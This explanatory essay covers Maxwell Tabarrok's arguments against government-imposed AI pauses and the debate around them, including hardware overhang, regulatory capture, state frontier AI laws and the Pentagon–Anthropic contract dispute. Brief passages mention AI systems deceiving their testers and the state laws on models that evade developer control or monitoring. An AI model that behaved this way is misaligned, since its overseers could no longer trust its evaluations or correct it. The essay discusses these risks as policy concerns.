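# Maxwell Tabarrok's case against pausing or slowing AI development

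## What an AI pause is and where Tabarrok stands in the debate

An AI pause is a temporary or open-ended halt to training AI models beyond a stated level of capability or computing power. A slowdown is a deliberate policy to make AI capabilities advance more slowly. People who favor either one usually have frontier models in mind, meaning models at or near the highest capability of their time. They mostly fear existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. Some of their opponents think AI is not very dangerous. Others, including the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok, accept the danger but expect a pause, or the governments that would run it, to make matters worse.

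Tabarrok is a Ph.D. candidate in economics at Harvard University and writes the blog Maximum Progress. FEE, the Foundation for Economic Education, lists a degree in economics and mathematics from the University of Virginia and research at Dartmouth College on metascience, the study of how societies fund and organize science. He made his case in five essays:

- *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (18 July 2022) is a reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes radically how it governs itself. Tabarrok answers that fast progress on many fronts also yields antidotes to dangerous inventions, and that a global surveillance state would add to the risk.
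- *Why Governments Can't be Trusted to Protect the Long-run Future* (3 November 2023) argues that politicians gain nothing from benefits that arrive decades after they leave office.
- *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (9 December 2023) concerns how easy it is to attack something compared with protecting it, and argues that past technological revolutions barely moved that balance.
- *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (22 April 2024) applies his distrust of governments to AI. It deals with misuse, which is harm done by people who use AI as a tool, and with misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that conflict with human interests.
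- *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* (2024) offers an explanation for the stability he had described: the more value a new weapon threatens, the more defenders can afford to spend on stopping it.

### The letter of March 2023

The best-known call for a pause is an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk, called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and outside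 experts would write shared safety protocols strict enough to make any system that followed them safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

In its answers to common questions, FLI (2023) stressed that the request was narrow. It covered training models larger than GPT-4, but not other AI research or products already on the market. The length was less clear because "at least six months" sets only a minimum. Anyone who doubted that six months would produce such protocols could read the letter as support for a much longer halt. The fallback matters most for Tabarrok's argument because it relies on governments to impose the pause.

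### Kinds of pause

In September 2023 Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate about pausing AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, the website of a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. The blogger Scott Alexander summarized the debate in *Pause For Thought* (2023). All the participants thought AI was dangerous, and they roughly agreed on what a successful pause would involve. Governments would ban models that took more computing power to train than GPT-4, monitor high-performance chips at home, and refuse to export such chips to countries that did not join. The participants disagreed about whether a pause could work, whether it would help, and when it should begin and end.

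No one in the debate defended the letter's literal request, a pause of about six months. Most people expected the companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so the pause might have stopped nothing, and everyone would be roughly where they had started when it ended.

Alexander uses the term surgical pause for a pause timed just before AI becomes dangerous. Alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, goes better when researchers have advanced models to experiment on, so a pause of a given length is more useful if it comes late. A single leading laboratory could in principle do this alone by giving up part of its lead. In the comments under Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI, offered an initial guess that a one-year pause right around the arrival of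 artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do most of what people can do) might bring half the benefit of a ten-year one. The plan could fail because nobody recognizes the right moment. Waiting could also make a pause harder to enforce. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* argues that if research that once took a team of PhDs comes to need only one person in a garage with the latest model, the authorities will have far more trouble finding it.

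A conditional pause starts or ends with a stated event instead of a date. *Aim For Conditional AI Pauses*, a post by an anonymous researcher at a major laboratory, argues for this approach. David Manheim proposes a pause that would end once governments have set up an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency would approve small models with little review and test frontier models for dangerous abilities such as hacking computers or spreading copies of themselves. Alexander grants that such agencies tend to block good things along with bad ones. American medicines are mostly safe, but many people die because approvals are slow. He thinks an overcautious regulator may be worth having if the danger is extinction. Tabarrok expects regulation to fail differently, by holding back the useful applications while governments keep the dangerous ones for their armed forces.

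An indefinite pause appeals to people who doubt that any test would be good enough. A sufficiently capable system might deceive its examiners, or be dangerous even inside the test environment. Rob Bensinger defended this position in the debate, and it underlies the case for taking the issue to the public made by Holly Elmore, an organizer of protests against AI companies. Matthew Barnett (2023) made the main objection in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, which sorts past moratoriums into two groups. Some ended quickly, such as the voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research in 1974 and the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Others became lasting bans, such as the one on above-ground nuclear tests. Barnett thinks that campaigning for a generic pause makes a lasting ban more likely, and that an indefinite AI pause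 would probably do net harm. In an email that Alexander printed, Elmore wrote that the protesters mostly do want a long pause, one that lasts until alignment research or effective regulation has worked, and that keeps people alive if alignment turns out to be impossible.

### Hardware overhang

Hardware overhang, or compute overhang, is computing power that accumulates unused during a pause and could allow a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends. AI improves partly because researchers find better training methods and partly because computing gets cheaper and more plentiful. According to Alexander, a ban on large training runs would slow the first process a little but not the second.

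Suppose the largest practical training run uses an amount C of computing power when a pause begins, and usable computing power grows fourfold a year. Developers could use 4C after one year and 16C after two. Without a pause, they would have built models at each size along the way and found faults in the weaker ones before moving on. After a two-year pause, the first new model can use sixteen times the computing power of any model people have experience with. More generally, a pause of T years at a yearly growth factor g allows a jump of g to the power T, so a six-month pause at fourfold growth allows only a doubling. The final level is no higher than it would have been without a pause, but developers reach it without learning from the intermediate models. Nora Belrose argued against any pause in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, and a central reason was the resulting danger of a fast takeoff,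 a burst of progress too quick to study or correct.

The sixteenfold figure is an illustration, and the actual increase depends on what keeps growing. A fourfold yearly rise would require companies to keep buying chips and building data centers at full speed while the law forbids them to train anything larger. If the only change were that chips' performance per dollar doubled every two and a half years, a sixteenfold increase would take ten years. Companies barred from training new models would have less reason to buy chips, though they would still need many to run the models they already sell.

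Advocates of a pause can reply more directly that it could also cover chips and algorithms. If governments limit chip production and research into more efficient training, fewer chips and algorithmic improvements accumulate during the pause. Governments could also lift the pause in stages, each only after researchers agree that the next step is safe. That answers the objection in principle, but it requires a much larger policy than the one FLI asked for in 2023, when the signatories wanted authorities to track large pools of computing power but did not ask for a halt to chip-making. Alexander argues that if hardware and methods both keep improving, people will eventually be able to train dangerous models on laptops, and a lasting ban would then require surveillance of ordinary computers.

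A gradual end to the pause is also hard to guarantee. Belrose expects governments to face political pressure to lift the pause as soon as countries outside the agreement begin to catch up. Zach Stein-Perlman, a participant more sympathetic to pausing, raised the same risk: the US government could end the pause early because China was catching up, when the amount of unused computing power was greatest.

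### Rivals who do not pause

If the United States pauses and China does not, the pause only shrinks the American lead. A pause puts the companies that care most about safety at a similar disadvantage, since they are the most likely to comply. Alexander therefore argues that a surgical pause should last no longer than the lead over rivals. If Western laboratories are on the verge of dangerous AI and China is two years behind, they should spend almost two years on safety work and then resume while still ahead. Belrose warns that under a pause, the least safety-minded researchers would move to laboratories in countries that had not paused, and illegal laboratories would rent computing power abroad. Relations between the countries that paused and those that did not would turn hostile, perhaps to the point of war over a data center.

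Gerald Monroe had argued that such restraint is impossible because many countries built nuclear weapons. Manheim replied by pointing to successful arms limitation agreements, the bans on human cloning and ozone-depleting chemicals, and the number of countries that never built a bomb. He later conceded that a full moratorium would be harder to get than he had argued. Alexander's more modest answer seems right as far as it goes: governments can negotiate a treaty and sign only if enough others do, so they can begin talks even if they expect China to refuse.

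Other critics objected to how the argument portrays China. In *Careless talk on US-China AI competition* (2023), Oliver Sourbut warned that some common rhetoric about the rivalry was crude enough to be counterproductive and dangerous. In 2023 companies, not governments, were pursuing the most advanced AI, and most of those companies were American or British. China's government had by then done more to regulate AI than the US government had, while some technologists in San Francisco openly looked forward to AI replacing humanity. Stein-Perlman accepted the argument's conclusion without casting China as a villain. He worried mainly that a larger number of leading laboratories, spread over rival countries, would find it harder to coordinate when it mattered.

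The two-year example has a more basic problem. If no one could control the system that the race produces, building it first is worth nothing, and the pause should last as long as it takes to make the system safe. A lead is valuable only if the leader can use it to make the system safe in the time available. Participants disagreed about this depending on how hard they thought alignment was, and Manheim came away convinced that most of the disagreement was about predictions and very little about values.

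### Tabarrok's different grounds

The objections about overhang and the shrinking lead come from Belrose, Barnett, Alexander's summary and other contributors to that debate, not from Tabarrok. In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, his essay closest to the subject, Tabarrok expects governments to race each other to military AI whatever rules they write for companies, but he does not urge anyone to beat China. He concedes that competition among companies "may push progress too fast", and that government control would probably slow AI down overall. He argues that someone can welcome a slower pace and still have no reason to trust a government to bring it about safely.

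Earlier, Tabarrok had been more hostile to slowness itself. In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, he argued that speed shortens the time between a dangerous invention and its remedy. The one good reason he saw to slow down was that it might help people tell dangerous technologies from safe ones in advance, but he doubted that regulators could do this accurately. He did not object to researchers declining to work on things that look obviously dangerous. Replying to critics of the essay, he wrote that individuals should make such choices, because they are voluntary and other people's different choices hedge against mistakes. His case therefore applies to a moratorium imposed by governments, but largely not to a laboratory that voluntarily stops training.

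Even there, his argument may fit a pause less well than it fits ordinary regulation. Much of it concerns regulatory capture, in which a rule or agency comes to serve the industry or group it was meant to restrain, and detailed permit systems create many opportunities for that. In the comments under *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, another reader asked Kokotajlo which regulations he favored. He answered that part of the appeal of a pause was that it would be harder to capture than more nuanced rules. He also thought the companies were too powerful to let a pause happen.

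### Proposals in 2026

By the summer of 2026, employees of frontier AI companies were asking for something close to a pause. In an open letter, 1,224 of them called for the ability to control how fast the most advanced models improve. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* called it the most important of its kind in years. Not everyone in the movement was satisfied. On 30 July, Elmore, by then at the campaign group PauseAI US, discussed with the journalist Robert Wright whether the signatories had asked for too little (NonZero Newsletter, 2026).

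Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI went further in a statement that *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted on 6 September. He believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. He also wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. Tabarrok's argument is relevant to that last point but has little bearing on voluntary slowdowns.

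In Congress, the push comes from a mixed coalition. *Press Play To Continue* describes people worried about jobs, the environment, concentrated power and the politics of technology executives, who want to intervene drastically in the pace of AI, though not all of them want a pause. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a bill to halt the construction of data centers, the buildings full of chips where companies train and run their models. This would be a slowdown rather than a pause, since companies could keep training in the data centers they already have. The bill would limit hardware, which the 2023 letter did not, so it would shrink any overhang inside the United States, but by itself it would not stop better algorithms or new data centers abroad.

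## Why he expects government control to make AI more dangerous

In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Tabarrok argues that a government is made up of thousands of individuals who look after their own welfare, and that elections and laws tie them only loosely to the public interest. Officials answer to voters in their own country during their own terms, but most of the harm from existential risk falls on foreigners and people not yet born, so he expects officials to neglect it. They benefit from military strength and from favors to small, well-organized groups. He concludes that regulation would slow civilian AI but spare military and police uses, which he considers the most dangerous. Governments would also train large models of their own, perhaps with less interest or skill in safety than companies have, so misalignment would remain a danger.

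Tabarrok concedes that competition may push AI too fast and that private development has large externalities, meaning costs or benefits that fall on people other than the decision-makers. But he argues that the existence of these problems does not show that governments can solve them. Anyone who proposes regulation needs a reason to think that officials will reliably improve the companies' incentives, and he finds it hard to see one.

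### What officials stand to lose

Tabarrok cites public debt and climate change as evidence of government neglect. Governments borrow at the expense of future taxpayers, and they subsidize fossil fuels while ignoring remedies such as a carbon tax. In both cases, most of the harm falls on people who cannot vote in the next election.

Extinction is different because it would kill the voters too. US agencies value a prevented death at roughly $10 million or more when they assess regulations. At $10 million, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × 340 million people × $10 million, or $34 trillion, to the present US population alone. That is more than a year of the country's economic output. Even a selfish electorate would therefore have ample reason to pay for protection, although Tabarrok is right that its own losses would be a tiny part of what extinction would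 destroy.

Whether officials act on that reason depends on whether they believe the danger is real and close. Seth Herd, replying to Tabarrok on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that very few people in government understood the argument for existential risk, and that officials care about their own children and grandchildren. A politician with four years left in office can ignore a catastrophe expected in forty years more easily than one expected in three. The part of the argument about terms of office therefore weakens as dangerous AI gets nearer, but the part about borders still holds, because each country would prefer that others make the sacrifices for safety that benefits everyone.

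### The farmer's land and the company's shares

Another LessWrong reader, cousin_it, asked why anyone who distrusts governments for being shortsighted would rely on companies that care about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered with an example from his 2023 essay on governments and the long-run future. A farmer about to retire still has a reason to preserve the soil, because the farmer will sell the land and buyers pay for its future harvests, while an official at the end of a term has nothing to sell.

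As a hypothetical example, suppose land earns $10,000 a year indefinitely and buyers want a 5 percent return. They will pay $10,000 / 0.05, or $200,000. If the farmer damaged the soil to get an extra $15,000 from the last harvest, the land would earn only $8,000 a year afterwards and its price would fall to $160,000. The farmer would lose $40,000 to gain $15,000, and so leaves the soil alone.

The example does not apply well to extinction. Asset prices do reflect the risk a little: if buyers believed that everything had a 1 percent chance of ending each year, they would pay only about $10,000 / 0.06, or $167,000, for the same land. But the farmer controls the soil and has no control over an AI laboratory, whose shareholders could profit from taking the risk. Suppose their company is worth $1 trillion, and a new model would raise its value to $1.2 trillion but has a 1 percent chance of killing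 everyone. The expected value is 0.99 × $1.2 trillion, or about $1.19 trillion, so the share price would rise even if it fully reflected the risk. The expected number of deaths is about 80 million. Fear of dying along with everyone else may well restrain shareholders, but it would also restrain officials.

Traders also cannot correct the price in the usual way, because someone who thinks the market underrates the risk of extinction cannot collect on that bet if nobody is left to pay. At most, they can borrow and spend beforehand. Markets account for the long term better than politicians do when one person bears most of the consequences, as the owner of a field does, but extinction would affect everyone.

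Tabarrok conceded to cousin_it that companies' incentives are badly misaligned in important ways, but returned to whether government can be relied on to improve them. Cousin_it thought the argument proved too much, because if elected representatives followed only their own interests, each would obey the highest bidder and democracy would be pointless. Political parties also outlast their leaders, and a party that expects to fight the next election has something to lose from a bad reputation, though this restrains it less than a sale price would.

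### Nuclear weapons and military AI

Tabarrok considered military competition the most obvious way governments would trade the world's safety for national advantage. When he wrote, militaries were already using autonomous drones in combat in Ukraine and Israel, and the US military had contracts with Palantir and Anduril for AI used in strategy and weapons. He also expected governments to want AI for predictive policing and propaganda.

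Tabarrok expects government control of AI to follow the same pattern as government control of nuclear technology. Governments regulated it strictly, raced each other to build the most dangerous weapons in history, and cracked down on civilian use. The world ended up with nuclear arms on at least one side of every major flashpoint and a nuclear power industry that he calls worse than stagnant.

The history shows that governments will race for a decisive weapon, but not that regulating civilian reactors made the race worse. The United States used atomic bombs in 1945, before any civilian nuclear industry existed. Looser rules for power stations would have led to more electricity, but not fewer warheads. They might even have spread nuclear weapons further, since India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

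David Mathers made the general objection, in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, that different kinds of government involvement can vary independently. A state can leave OpenAI alone while spending heavily on military AI, he wrote, so fear of militarization is no reason to oppose rules for companies. He added that commercial laboratories were doing much of the basic science, so any rule that slowed them, even one meant to protect the jobs of voice actors in cartoons, would slow military AI too.

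Tabarrok's claim and Mathers's reply are partly about different quantities. Tabarrok predicts that the most dystopian uses of AI would speed up relative to others. If regulation halved the pace of civilian AI and cut the pace of military AI by a quarter, military AI would advance relative to civilian AI, but armies would still get each new capability later than they would without regulation. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe should care mostly about that delay, though the military's relative gain is a reason for concern if the fear is of state power over citizens.

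Even if the objection is right, an advocate who convinces officials that AI could end the world may also convince them that they must have it first. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* tells short stories about how heavy AI regulation could make extinction more likely, and predicts that more than one of these dynamics will occur if such rules pass. On LessWrong, the commenter quetzal_rainbow replied that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had already drawn governments' attention, so keeping quiet would no longer help. On this view, stopping governments from doing bad alignment work requires a law that restrains them.

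### Environmental law and specific advocacy

Tabarrok also argues that good intentions often don't survive the legislative process. He cites a 2023 Senate hearing where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified. Senators asked about royalties for local news and for the country singer Garth Brooks. Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's warning that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. Tabarrok had already argued, in replies about an earlier essay, that knowing the right policy is easier than getting governments to adopt it. Economists have known for centuries that farm subsidies are wasteful, yet almost every country pays them.

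Tabarrok's main example is the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. He treats the environmental movement of the 1970s as a reasonable upper limit on what AI safety lobbying could achieve. That movement won laws that bound the federal government against its ordinary interests. But he argues that NEPA now obstructs the move away from fossil fuels, exempting oil, gas and highways but not solar farms, wind farms or high-speed rail. He warns that many AI safety proposals rely on permits much as NEPA does.

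His summary of the law leaves out some details. NEPA applies only to projects that need federal approval, money or land, and a well-known set of exemptions for oil and gas drilling came from a separate statute, the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The later date supports his argument because it suggests that an organized industry can get relief decades after a movement has won.

Trevor Levin, who posts as tlevin, replied that Tabarrok had shown only that governments will regulate AI badly by default, not that advocating particular rules does harm. Tabarrok cited NEPA as a case of such harm, because environmentalists got the specific powers they asked for and others then used them for different ends. He added that every argument for fearing AI also supports nonsensical policies. Levin then asked why NEPA should be the model rather than the Clean Air Act, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate accounting,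 or the bans on leaded gasoline and on CFCs, the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. To win the point, Tabarrok would have to show that failures like NEPA are more common than those laws or more relevant to AI. Advocates who stay out also leave the debate to people pushing worse rules.

Levin makes the stronger argument here, and the CFC ban is his best example. Ozone loss was the kind of slow, global harm that Tabarrok expects governments to ignore, yet they acted together against it. It was also an easier problem than AI, because manufacturers could switch to other chemicals and no army's power depended on CFCs. The bans on CFCs and leaded gasoline both prohibited a defined substance, which leaves less room for later exemptions than a procedure of studies and permits. That favors simple limits, such as a ceiling on training runs, over case-by-case approval.

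Another commenter, Mjreard, accused Tabarrok of ignoring what people can achieve at the margin. Mjreard argued that Germany's energy policy may have been bad overall, but those who pushed for its early investment in solar research did a great deal of good without having to support restrictions on nuclear power. Tabarrok called this fair and made a narrower claim, that even specific advocacy is risky because others can use the fear behind it for other ends. This claim is easier to defend, but it gives advocates a reason to be careful rather than to stop.

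### Whether the alternative is worse

Kokotajlo was frustrated that Tabarrok had not engaged with the advocates' real position. He wrote that they know regulation often goes wrong or ends in regulatory capture, but support it because they think leaving AGI unregulated is even more dangerous. He asked what Tabarrok expected to happen without regulation. A law with a fair chance of failing may still be worth passing if misaligned AI is likely to kill everyone by default, but it may do more harm than good if the companies will probably avoid that without it. *AI Regulation is Unsafe* does not estimate how likely either scenario is.

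Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI, partly agreed with Tabarrok. He doubted that supporters of regulation had thought hard about how capture could raise existential risk, since he had seen almost no writing on it. He also distrusted arguments that a bad policy is worth trying because everything else is worse. He argued that people who believe the world is doomed should consider that they may be wrong, and avoid ruining the scenarios in which things would have gone well. He thought the rules that would satisfy people who put the chance of doom above 80 percent carried a significant risk of causing a catastrophe themselves, either through totalitarianism or because governments would be worse at alignment than companies.

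Orpheus16 answered that nearly all the policy people he regularly spoke to had considered such outcomes. Ngo accepted this but said he meant papers, talks or at least blog posts. Kokotajlo recalled telling Ngo that capture was the most likely result, and compared regulation to surgery on a patient who will probably die without it. Wei Dai, whose parents had lived under totalitarian rule, thought AGI itself made totalitarianism more likely and supported a pause partly for that reason.

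Kokotajlo did not want more regulation in general, but at minimum he wanted companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that no one could build AGI in secret. They would also publish the goals and limits their models are supposed to have, along with the arguments for believing the models have them. At the other extreme, he imagined a single United Nations project in which many countries would vote on each major training run. Tabarrok's objections barely apply to the minimum, because it gives officials few favors to hand out, but the United Nations project would concentrate power in just the way he and Ngo fear.

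### The laws of 2025 and 2026

In April 2024 Tabarrok wrote that regulating misalignment was outside every government's Overton window, the range of policies politicians will seriously consider. That claim was too strong even then. Oliver Sourbut, who worked at the UK's AI Safety Institute, replied that the institute was examining misalignment as well as misuse, though he called the situation "contingent and precious". Mathers pointed out that a member of President Biden's cabinet had just chosen the alignment researcher Paul Christiano for a senior post at the institute's American counterpart.

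California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, after the governor had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, the year before. The law covers what are, by any ordinary reading, misalignment risks. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the catastrophic risks it covers include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Developers must tell the state if a model, outside a test designed to provoke this, deceives them to escape their monitoring in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Companies with revenue above $500 million must also publish how they handle the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight.

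The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same definitions and shortens the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the first of these laws to require yearly audits by independent outsiders, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

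All three laws are weak compared with a pause. Each lets the company write its own safety framework and penalizes it mainly for failing to publish, report or follow it. None lets an official stop a training run because the model looks dangerous. New York and Illinois cap penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so a company with $500 million in annual revenue would face a penalty of at most 0.2 percent of that revenue for a first violation. The laws only partly meet Kokotajlo's minimum, because in California and New York companies submit their assessments of risk from internal use to state officials in confidence, and those assessments are exempt from public-records laws.

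New York also scaled back its law before enacting it. The version that passed the legislature in 2025 required "appropriate" safeguards against unreasonable risks of disaster, according to Salib's *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025). Its maximum fines were $10 million and $30 million, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Lobbying could explain the change, but so could a wish to match California. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill introduced in February 2026, is a clearer warning about capture. It would shield developers that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly.

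The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act, which the European Parliament approved a month before Tabarrok published his essay, lists problems of control and alignment among the risks of general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. The Act exempts AI systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes.

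That exemption closely fits Tabarrok's prediction, and at least two of the American laws have a similar gap. California and New York exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk. The American exclusions are weaker evidence of motives than the European one, because the US Constitution gives states little power to regulate federal activity anyway. But these laws still do little to restrict the military uses that Tabarrok fears most.

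The federal government has not acted quite as Tabarrok warned. The Trump administration revoked Biden's order on AI, which had mainly directed agencies to study the risks with the labs, and has tried to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. Tabarrok's account of incentives predicts that officials will be eager for rapid development, but he expected regulation to hold civilian AI back, and in this case those incentives have led the federal government to resist regulating it. Salib, who is also skeptical of most AI regulation, argued in 2025 that critics who rejected the state bills in favor of a better federal law would probably get no law at all.

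### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The best evidence for Tabarrok's view of military motives is a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The two signed a $200 million agreement in July 2025. Anthropic later sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. When talks failed, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of Claude by the military and by contractors doing Pentagon work. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September 2026. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco had found a parallel designation unlawful.

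The dispute shows that the government was unwilling to let a supplier rule out two of the uses Tabarrok had worried about, and was ready to penalize the supplier for trying. It does not show that the Pentagon has used Claude in either way. AI regulation did not cause the dispute; the Pentagon used its procurement powers when no federal law on AI safety existed. This supports Mathers's point that a state can militarize AI without regulating companies. The dispute also supports his claim that military AI depends on commercial laboratories, since the model involved was a commercial one.

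The courts may still limit what the Pentagon can do. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

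The case poses a problem for Tabarrok's preferred alternative, which is to leave restraint to individuals and companies that choose it freely. Anthropic chose restraint, and the government punished it without needing any new AI law, so keeping regulators away from AI would not have protected the company. A law limiting what the military may do with AI might have protected it.

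## What delay would cost and what enforcing it would require

Tabarrok's distrust of governments would be a weaker argument against delay if waiting for better technology did no harm. In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, he argued that slow progress is also dangerous, because it postpones inventions that could protect people from earlier ones. He was answering Nick Bostrom, who had compared invention to drawing balls from an urn.

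### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided drawing one so far by luck, and nobody can put a ball back.

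His main example is a world where anyone could build a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and a battery. Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city regardless of the punishment, the world would have about 8,000 such people.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that a civilization that keeps inventing will probably be devastated unless it leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no institution can reliably make countries cooperate when their security is at stake, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's people, or a drop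 in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Tabarrok accepts that black balls may exist, but he argues that some inventions change how dangerous others are. Better vaccines would make an engineered virus less dangerous, and greater wealth would make many safety measures affordable. He assumes that every black ball has at least one antidote, and that a civilization with all possible technologies would be safe. On those assumptions, he argues that progress should be broad and fast.

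Drawing several balls at once helps most when only two are left, a weapon and its antidote. If people draw one at a time, the weapon has a 50 percent chance of coming first, and drawing both at once removes that risk. With 100 balls left, drawing ten at a time instead of one lowers the chance that the weapon comes before the antidote only from 50 to about 45 percent.

The pace of progress matters if people can survive for a while after the weapon arrives and before the antidote does. Suppose the weapon is ten years away and the antidote twenty. Doubling the pace would bring them five and ten years away, shortening the dangerous interval from ten years to five.

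A reader of the essay objected that even discovering a weapon and its antidote at the same time would not make anyone safe. The antidote has to be manufactured and distributed, perhaps everywhere and permanently, while someone may need to use the weapon only once. Tabarrok replied that the outcome depends on relative costs. A virus that costs $5 per infection might be countered by a vaccine at $1 a dose or a mask at 50 cents. He wrote that his premise holds if "antidote" means something powerful and cheap enough to counter the weapon when both arrive together.

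This definition rescues the premise but makes it harder to believe that every black ball has an antidote. Comparing prices can also be misleading, because an attacker with a contagious virus pays only for the first infections, and the disease then spreads by itself. Starting 1,000 infections would cost $5,000, while a dose for everyone on Earth would cost about $8 billion. Defenders have far more money than any terrorist, so they might still win, but they would have to spend it in time.

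### When speed lowers the risk

Whether faster progress is safer depends on where the risk comes from. The table below is an illustration, not a forecast. It gives humanity's chance of surviving until it has made another 50 dangerous inventions, after which it is assumed to be safe.

| Source of the risk | Over 50 years | Over 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% in each year | 61% | 78% |
| 1% from each invention | 61% | 61% |
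| 1% from each invention, or 2% if hurried | 61% | 36% |

Speed helps in the first case because people spend fewer years in danger. Nuclear arsenals are an example, because a war could begin in any year they exist. In the second case people take the same 50 gambles sooner, and in the third, haste makes each gamble riskier. Misaligned AI seems closer to the last two cases, because much of the danger comes from building a new system before anyone knows how to control it. If the risk per year and the risk per invention both start at 1 percent, doubling the pace is worthwhile only if the risk per invention stays below about 1.5 percent.

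Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell studied the same trade-off in a formal economic model. In the original 2020 version, *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner found that faster growth during a "time of perils" raises risk at first but improves humanity's chances in the long run. He added that a catastrophe may be unavoidable if growth adds a great deal of risk and the returns to research diminish quickly. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted the abstract of a later version by both researchers in a 2025 post, also titled *Existential Risk and Growth*. They conclude that if risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may be high. Growth brings technical solutions sooner and makes people richer, and so more willing to pay for safety.

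The paper, as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), distinguishes state risk, which accumulates while people live with existing dangers, from transition risk, which comes from advanced experiments. Doing the same experiments earlier leaves the total transition risk unchanged. But if doubling the pace of experiments more than doubles the danger per year, faster growth increases total transition risk. The safest growth rate may then be finite, but it is above zero as long as there is any state risk.

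A rate above zero can still be slower than today's. Suppose state risk is *s* per year, and transition risk is *k* per year at today's pace and rises with the square of the pace. At *v* times today's pace, the remaining progress takes 1/*v* times as long, so the total risk is proportional to *s*/*v* + *kv*, which is lowest when *v* is the square root of *s*/*k*. If *s* is 0.2 percent and *k* is 1 percent, the safest pace is about 0.45 times today's. Swapping the two figures makes it about 2.2 times today's. This example is much simpler than the published model, but it shows that supporters of a slowdown and supporters of acceleration could both accept the model's main result.

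The idea that wealth increases safety was also challenged in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an early draft. A critic there argued that states may spend on war and dangerous technology because they fear conquest, however rich they are. A pause on frontier AI also would not stop growth in general. Work on vaccines and protective equipment could continue, though without help from more advanced AI.

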